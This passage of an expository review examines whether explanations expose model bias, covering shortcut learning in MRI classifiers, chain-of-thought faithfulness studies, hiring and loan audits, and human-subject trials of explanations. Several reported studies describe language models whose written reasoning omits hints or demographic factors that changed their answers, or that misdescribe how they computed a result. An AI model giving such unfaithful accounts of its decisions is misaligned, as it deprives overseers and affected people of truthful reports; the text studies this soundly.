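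In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues tested networks that they already suspected of exploiting skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes the skull from a brain scan and leaves a sharp outline around the brain. They used 990 scans of Alzheimer's patients and 990 of healthy people. Rather than hide the relevant region, as *Mask of Truth* did, they reduced some versions of the whole image to pure black and white, which keeps shapes but removes the grey texture of the tissue.

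Networks trained on skull-stripped scans were 81.6% accurate, and those trained on the black-and-white versions were 78.1% to 81.6%. Networks trained on scans that kept the skull and the grey texture were 71.1% accurate. The heatmaps for the stripped scans highlighted the outline of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates a shortcut.

The retraining shows that a network can do well without the texture, but not that the original network ignored it. The networks could also have been using a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, which skull-stripping made easier to see. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's, and the researchers chose their black-and-white thresholds to preserve this shrinkage. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the highlighted outline is spurious, because neither the heatmaps nor the simpler check can show this.

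### Comparing errors between subgroups

If an analyst already suspects a signal, she can look at the cases in which it points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) describes such a check for text classifiers. Suppose the word "Oscar" occurs mostly in positive film reviews. The analyst takes the negative reviews that contain it and calculates how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = \text{positive} \mid \text{"Oscar" present},\; y = \text{negative})$$

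Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. The classifier may be relying on the word if this rate is significantly higher than for reviews without it. Reviews that mention Oscars could also be harder to classify for other reasons, so *UNMASK* uses the comparison only to choose which words to test with counterfactual texts.

The calculation is easy and needs no heatmap, but it requires enough cases that break the pattern. If 990 of 1,000 tagged X-rays belong to one class and the model misclassifies three of the other ten, its true error rate on images like those ten could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Delzer and Bender found that a shortage of such cases also makes choosing between corrected models unreliable. In the first COVID-19 dataset, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so there were no exceptions. DeGrave and colleagues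 had to create some by moving the letters from one X-ray to another.

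## Whether explanations of language models reveal their biases

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can give reasons for its output in plain words. If it refuses a loan, the lender can ask why, and the reply will usually sound sensible. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning rely on such text as an account of how the model works. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

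### Three kinds of explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues count input attributions, written reasoning and features from inside the model as post-hoc explanations.

Input attributions work much as they do for tables and images, except that the features are words or parts of words. A protected attribute is rarely a single feature in a text, so its attribution may be split among several clues, such as a name, a pronoun and the mention of a women's sports club. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the attributions fall mainly on that reasoning instead of the original text. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* excluded such models for this reason.

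Self-explanations are the reasons a model writes for its own answer, either after the answer or before it, as a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought, which the user may not see, before the final answer. SHAP values add up to the model's output by construction, but a written reason is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer. A chain of thought can still affect the answer, since the model processes its own text as it continues.

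Internal features are patterns in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. As with TCAV, an analyst can use labelled examples to find the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features without labels. Only a few of these features are active at once, and someone then has to work out what each one means.

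Internal features can contradict a self-explanation. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal features showed that it used something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" alongside ordinary addition. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described only adding digit by digit and carrying.

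### Changing the input and reading the reasons

The standard test of a self-explanation has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Change one thing in the input and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the written reasons mention the thing that changed.

Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

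Turpin and colleagues also tested models on questions about social stereotypes. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the models frequently justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature behind the stereotype. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used this task with 30 ambiguous questions, each about two people, and measured how much each part of a question affected the answer. The explanations consistently left out the people's identities, however much these affected the answers. GPT-4o had the lowest faithfulness score, below the older GPT-3.5.

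The best-known early figures for reasoning models come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave models hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026) ran a similar test in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly related to model size.

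These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgements are judged. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure counted any keyword match as an acknowledgement and passed the remaining cases to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
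| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young thinks this is partly because his hints were more explicit.

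In a rougher count based on keywords, the models also mentioned the hint much more often in their hidden reasoning (about 87.5% of traces) than in their final answers (28.6%). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. An auditor who can read the traces may therefore learn about an influence that an applicant would never see.

There is less public evidence about the newest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report them differently.

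### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A few sentences can't report everything a large network computes. In their experiments with small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed the test. When they replaced the reasoning in these failed cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

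They also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned a professor's hint rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Even a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, since $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the metadata or in visual markings.

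This objection matters for judging whether a model's reasoning is genuine, but much less for finding bias. If an explanation leaves out that an applicant's sex changed the decision, she can't learn this from it, whether the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful.

When an explanation mentions a factor, that doesn't prove the factor affected the decision, either. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed the facts of decision problems unrelated to demographic bias. When the researchers raised a probability, 92% to 97% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned the increase, but the model changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

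### Hiring, loans and doctors

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and a model might be more or less open about race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this by having models decide whom to interview from real résumés, changing only the signs of race and gender. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, there was almost no gap in interview rates. When the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

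Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither check found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and they found no acknowledgement of the signal in the reasoning for any of them. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

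Asking a model for reasons can also change its bias. With one company's description in the prompt, three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning first, then returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on anonymised résumés from Singapore that still contained clues such as languages and hobbies. The models favoured clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and asking for explanations may instead have amplified this bias. An auditor therefore has to test a model with the same kind of prompt that the employer uses.

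Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that the reasoning doesn't disclose. Their procedure doesn't need a list of suspected attributes:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite.
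3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The procedure reports an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

They tested seven models this way. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

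The procedure also found preferences that nobody had specified beforehand, such as one for Spanish speakers in a job that didn't require Spanish. Some models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues call any such systematic shift a "bias". Whether the shift is unfair is a separate judgement, since good English, for example, might be relevant to some decisions.

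Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. But some of Grok's remarks dismissed the attribute as irrelevant, and the procedure sometimes counted these as disclosures. The models did discuss many other attributes that affected their decisions, such as living near the workplace. The low rates for undisclosed biases aren't averages across all attributes, because the procedure discards every attribute that the reasoning cites often.

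*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) provides a count without that selection. Models chose between doctors who differed in patient ratings, price, gender, ethnicity and position in the list, and the researchers coded 21,143 of the reasons the models gave. Gender accounted for 3.0% of the measured influence on the choices and ethnicity for 3.5%, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons, or about six. An auditor who relied on these reasons would have missed the demographic effects, although a brief explanation might reasonably leave out such minor factors.

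The direction of a bias can change with the task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions had identical work history, education and skills, but differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average, and the descriptive words accounted for part of the gap. The models' written recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, but this mostly repeated the words the researchers had put into the résumés.

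### Predicting decisions from the reasons

The results are more favourable if the question is whether self-explanations help someone predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its decision about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

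$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Under Günther and colleagues' definition, only what an explanation rules out with certainty counts, while in this test better guesses count too.

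Much of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The drop was consistent, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

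In a task about predicting people's incomes, however, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in race or sex. They were more likely to mislead when the cases differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations mislead mainly because models struggle to describe complicated criteria, rather than because models hide social bias. But race and sex may have had little effect on these decisions, in which case an explanation could leave them out without misleading anyone.

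### Highlighted words in hate-speech detectors

Input attributions have done better at identifying individual biased predictions. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* tested 16 variants of common methods on models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. For each comment $x$ that mentions a group, the researchers replaced the group with others, for example "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured the change in the probability of the predicted label:

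$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \bigl|\,f(x) - \text{average of } f(x') \text{ over the other groups}\,\bigr|$$

Here $x'$ is the comment with another group in it. They then checked whether this number was higher when the words for the group had larger attributions. The best methods were occlusion, which removes a word and measures how the output changes, and versions of the gradient that ignore its sign.

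On 4,000 comments that mentioned race, they ranked the predictions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by the size of these attributions. The average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. Asking a language model to spot the biased predictions worked much less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own predictions, and these were less biased than the rest. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the others.

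However, the researchers had a list of words for each group. Anyone with such a list can test for the bias directly by replacing the words, just as they could test directly for the effect of a suspected tag on an X-ray. Occlusion is very similar to this test.

Direct measurement also worked better than attributions for choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked the models by their average attributions on a small validation set, and separately by their measured unfairness on the same comments. No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement, which ranked the language models perfectly and often required less computation.

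Attributions were more useful during training. The researchers added a penalty for large attributions on words for groups:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

The first term measures the model's errors, the second measures the attributions on those words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty consistently reduced the differences between groups in how much toxic speech the detector missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. With methods based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different words), the penalty also hid bias from the explanations, but occlusion and most of the better gradient methods could still identify biased predictions afterwards.

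### Features inside the model

Karvonen and Marks used internal features to reduce the gaps in their hiring experiment. They averaged a model's activations for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, and took the differences as directions for race and gender. They then shifted the activations $v$ at each layer to a neutral point along each direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

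In this formula, $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5.

One of their experiments also helped to explain a bias. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Shifting the activations along the race and gender directions, which came from a separate set of texts, removed most of the gap. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college, and were not just responding to something else, such as its reputation.

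This doesn't show that internal features are better at finding biases than simpler methods. Karvonen and Marks supplied the labels for race and gender and already knew about the gaps from comparing interview rates. A sparse autoencoder might reveal associations that nobody thought to label, and *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) considers this use for medical models.

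A fair comparison would test both approaches on models with known hidden biases. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their own procedure this way, which only changes the inputs. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias without disclosing it, in 40 variations, and the procedure detected the bias in 34 of them. A method based on internal features requires access to the model's activations. To justify that requirement, it would have to detect more of these biases or find ones that changing the inputs misses.

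## What people gain from explanations, including when the model is biased

An explanation can reveal something true about a model without helping the person who reads it. A loan officer who sees SHAP values next to a prediction may make better decisions, or she may make the same decisions and feel more confident in them. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four main outcomes, which don't always change together.

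| Outcome | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | How often the person's own decisions are right |
| Ability to predict the model | How often she correctly says what the model would do in another case |
| Suitable reliance | Whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
| Trust or satisfaction | How she rates the model or the explanation |

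For example, an officer could learn to predict the lender's model perfectly and still not know which of its predictions are wrong. Mayne and colleagues measured this ability to predict a model, but used language models instead of human readers.

### The AI-only control

Suppose a lender tests its loan officers on old applications where it already knows who repaid. It randomly divides the officers into four groups. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each group, using invented numbers.

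| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 65% | 66% |
| Prediction | 75% | 75% |

The officers who saw a prediction and an explanation did 10 points better than those who worked unaided. The lender might conclude that explanations improve decisions. But the officers who saw only the prediction did just as well, so the whole gain came from the prediction. They are the AI-only control, and a study without such a group can't show what the explanation added. (The top right cell is hard to fill in practice. SHAP values, for instance, give the prediction away because they add up to it.)

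*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who decided without AI help, with a model's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Participants chose between two answers in tasks built from real-world data. The predictions tended to help them, but the study found no clear further benefit from adding explanations.

Accuracy can also stay the same while reliance changes for the worse. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants.

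| What the officers see | Times they follow the model when it is right (of 80) | Times they follow it when it is wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 68 | 13 | 68 + 7 = 75 |
| Prediction and explanation | 72 | 17 | 72 + 3 = 75 |

The officers with explanations follow the model more often in both kinds of case. They make fewer mistakes of their own and catch fewer of the model's. For any yes-or-no decision, let $p$ be the probability that the model is right, $a$ the probability that the person follows it when it is right, and $b$ the probability that she follows it when it is wrong. Then

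$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation that merely makes the model more convincing raises both $a$ and $b$. If the model is accurate enough, the person's accuracy goes up even though she gets worse at noticing its mistakes.

### The average effect on accuracy

Individual experiments disagree about whether explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, reports a gain. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people saw the explanation while making decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because those people might have improved with practice.

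The studies used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy in the control group}}{\text{standard deviation across participants}}$$

If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| Prediction with explanation, compared with | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
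|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With the same standard deviation, these effects would be gains of about 5 points and 1 point. The two rows are based on partly different studies, so the difference between them isn't the exact effect of the prediction. Still, most of the gain over unaided work clearly comes from the prediction.

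The small remaining effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated the risk of bias, meaning the risk that faults in a study's design or reporting distorted its result, as low in 17 studies, moderate in 12 and high in four. The most common problem was that researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups or check that the groups were alike at the start. Compared with predictions alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in the moderate-risk studies and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer statistically significant.

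Only four studies were high-risk, and they may have differed from the others in more than quality, so the link between high risk and larger gains doesn't prove that design faults produced those gains. But the upper end of the interval for all the studies was only 0.16, and the link makes a substantial average benefit even less likely.

Outside a few unusual cases, the effects of explanations were fairly uniformly small. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average effect hardly changed (0.10), and the share of variation that chance couldn't account for fell from 50% to 15%. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with averages of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag sees more variation than his own check suggests. He thinks the near-zero average hides large benefits in some settings and harm in others, and concludes that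 the effect depends on how well the explanation suits the task.

The estimate has been stable as evidence has accumulated. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. It found that people did better with explained predictions than with no support, but it found no effect of adding explanations to predictions. An earlier version of Haag's analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2024), covered 16 studies and also estimated the effect at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. Adding more studies has narrowed the interval just enough to exclude zero, without increasing the estimate. The three analyses share many of their studies, so they don't confirm the result independently.

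### Doctors reading medical images

Many participants in such experiments are members of the public, and a specialist might get more from an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Most were small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk.

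The table shows how many studies found a positive effect, among those that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical work, as clinicians rated it | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as not accepting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

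The 23 positive results for decisions don't all show that explanations helped, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with no AI as well as with AI alone. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with the model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The review counts the full 6-point rise as a benefit, but 5.2 points came before the neurosurgeons saw any explanation, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

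Other low-risk studies had similar or worse results. In one, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with heatmaps in their routine reading of chest X-rays for COVID-19, but they didn't change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse with detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the system, and they found the detailed versions harder to understand. In a third, 27 ophthalmologists saw six kinds of output, and many understood less than they thought. This is a reason to be cautious about the table's high ratings for understanding, since many studies simply asked clinicians how clear an explanation was.

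Some results are favourable. A trial in three medical centres reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and medical concepts work better than heatmaps. The best-controlled evidence for this is an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. The counterfactual group reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and these outcomes do not measure diagnostic accuracy. Haag's pooled results, which come mostly from outside medicine, show no advantage in accuracy for examples or counterfactuals.

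### Two studies of skin cancer diagnosis

Two experiments by overlapping teams tested explanations on dermatologists and reached different conclusions. The first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed the same images three times, at least two weeks apart: unaided, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and outlined where the model had found them.

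These explanations are only partly post-hoc. The model first predicts the features and then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it, so the diagnosis is based on the named features. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that marks the image regions that most influenced the output. If explanations in the doctors' own vocabulary don't help, an ordinary heatmap is unlikely to help either.

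The second experiment used an improved model, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists and left out the unaided stage (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
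| Images per person | 15, one of them a repeat | 16 |
| Accuracy of the model in tests | 81% | 86.5% |
| Clinicians, unaided | 66.2% | – |
| Clinicians, with the prediction | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Clinicians, with the prediction and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Gain from the explanation | 0.9 points, not significant | 2.8 points, significant |

The second team suggests several reasons for the difference. Participants in both studies made diagnoses, but those in the first also had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The second model was more accurate. It also showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the first, they say, showed every feature it had predicted, including doubtful ones. That doesn't quite match the first paper, which reports that the model showed a doubtful feature only when it had no confident one.

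Chance alone could plausibly explain why one study found a significant gain and the other did not. The gain of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so even if the first study's gain of 0.9 points were exact, the difference of 1.9 points would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Both results are compatible with a true gain of one or two points.

Some of the gain in the second study could also come from seeing each image twice, because every dermatologist saw the same images in the same order, first with the predictions and then with the explanations. However, the first study also showed the predictions before the explanations and found hardly any improvement. In the second study, the 25 participants tested on site with better eye-tracking equipment went from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant for so small a group. Across the whole study, 34 dermatologists improved, 20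 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The studies' findings also differ on who benefits. In the first, clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did so lost accuracy. The second study measured experience in years of practice instead, and found no relationship between experience and benefit.

### Trust without better judgement

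In the first skin cancer study, Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the model's. Explanations raised confidence by an average of 12% and trust by 18%, but hardly changed accuracy.

Clinicians in this study trusted the model's confident and uncertain predictions about equally, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96, even though the explanations showed them whether the model had "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" for a feature. Higher trust would be more useful if it were greater for predictions that warranted it. Trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the model and 4.80 when they disagreed, so they seem to have trusted it mainly when it confirmed what they already thought.

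They also agreed with the model more often once they saw explanations, up from 77.1% of cases to 79.5%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The second increase was not statistically significant, but it resembles the behavior of the invented loan officers, who followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong.

Studies that deliberately include wrong predictions offer little evidence that heatmaps help people catch them. In the largest that Ud Din and colleagues found, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their tendency to accept wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn these explanations by hand, so Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their main results. An eye-tracking study found that doctors looked no more closely at a heatmap when the model's advice was unsafe. In another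 study, 10 clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even when researchers had deliberately made it give wrong answers, whatever the format of the explanation.

In the two studies with positive safety results, clinicians had to do more of the reasoning themselves. The study with similar past cases left them to make the comparison. The other gave 10 clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the model. An argument against the model's answer gives the reader a reason to reject it if it is wrong, while an ordinary heatmap supports whatever answer the model gave. However, both studies were small.

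### Decisions with a biased model

A model that treats groups differently is a harder test, because its mistakes all point in the same direction. Suppose the lender's model approves 20 percentage points more of group A than of group B, although the groups are equally likely to repay. The officers have no bias of their own. They follow the model in a share $r$ of cases, without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise decide for themselves. Then

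$$\text{gap in final decisions} = r \times \text{gap in the model's recommendations}$$

If the officers follow the model 80% of the time, the final gap is 16 points. If an explanation convinces them to follow the model 90% of the time, the gap grows to 18 points. The explanation reduces the gap only if it leads the officers to overrule the biased recommendations in particular.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how far people pass on a model's bias. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public each read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described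 the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants decided without AI. The others received advice from a language model, GPT-2, which the researchers had trained either to treat demographic groups alike or to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. About 2,000 short example sentences were enough to produce the bias. The advice was either a recommendation, such as to call the police, or a flag that only marked the call for "risk of violence" and left the decision open.

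The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means participants treated the two groups alike. If they called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51% of African-American men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
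| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 | 1.54* | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49* | 0.79 |
| Public: African-American or white | 1.10 | 1.55* | 1.02 |
| Public: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72* | 0.83 |

Neither the clinicians nor the public showed a significant bias without AI, but both groups did when given biased recommendations, and medical training gave no clear protection. The bias disappeared when the same model only flagged the risk of violence. Neither recommendations nor flags from the unbiased model produced significant differences.

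Adam and colleagues conclude that the flags left people room to use their own judgement, but the flags also had much less influence overall than the recommendations. A biased recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would call them, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. Members of the public ignored the flags even when the model was unbiased. The clinicians' response was more promising, since flags from the unbiased model made their odds of calling the police about 1.6 times as high. They may have disregarded the biased model because it raised the alarm unreasonably often. In all these cases, people avoided the bias because they didn't follow the flags, not because they had recognised it.

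The summaries also mentioned race and religion openly. Participants may have taken more care to be fair than if the only clue had been a name or an accent, so the results without AI may understate people's own bias.

This experiment varied the wording of the advice and didn't include explanations. Explanations would have had to help people detect bias from only eight calls each, when no single recommendation could reveal that the model treated groups differently. A feature attribution might have helped by highlighting the word "Muslim", but it would have been much less helpful if the bias had worked through a proxy such as the man's address. In Adebayo and colleagues' blinded study of planted signals, only forewarned participants rejected the faulty model, which also suggests that people need to know what to look for.

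### Judging one's own ability

Explanations may help people by showing them the limits of their own knowledge, a benefit that experiments on accuracy don't measure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports an experiment with 149 German estate agents, who estimated the listing prices of four apartments from eight features, such as living space and year of construction. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the real price. For each apartment, the agents could use their own estimate or hand the task to a model without seeing its answer.

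Beforehand, half of the agents saw SHAP plots of how each feature generally affected the model's predicted prices, and explanations of its predictions for three example apartments. The others saw the same apartments and the model's predicted prices for them, but no explanations. All the agents then said what share of their own estimates they expected to be correct.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
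|---|---|---|
| Share the agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Average overconfidence | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |

About three quarters of the improvement came from lower confidence. The rise in accuracy was small and could have been due to chance. The agents with explanations also handed more tasks to the model and chose better which ones to hand over. A second experiment tested whether the findings held in another field by having 200 finance and insurance professionals predict whether people would repay loans. Across the two experiments, the effect occurred mainly when the explanations showed people that the model's reasoning differed from their own.

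These agents were so overconfident that almost anything that made them doubt themselves would have brought their expectations closer to the truth. The same doubt could do harm if the person is already too cautious or the model is wrong. The paper gives the example of a loan officer who learns that a model puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client, and starts to doubt her own judgement of new clients. She is right to rely on the model more if it has learned a real pattern, but if the weight reflects a bias against new clients, the explanation has led her to defer to the model when she should have overruled it.

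### Learning from feedback

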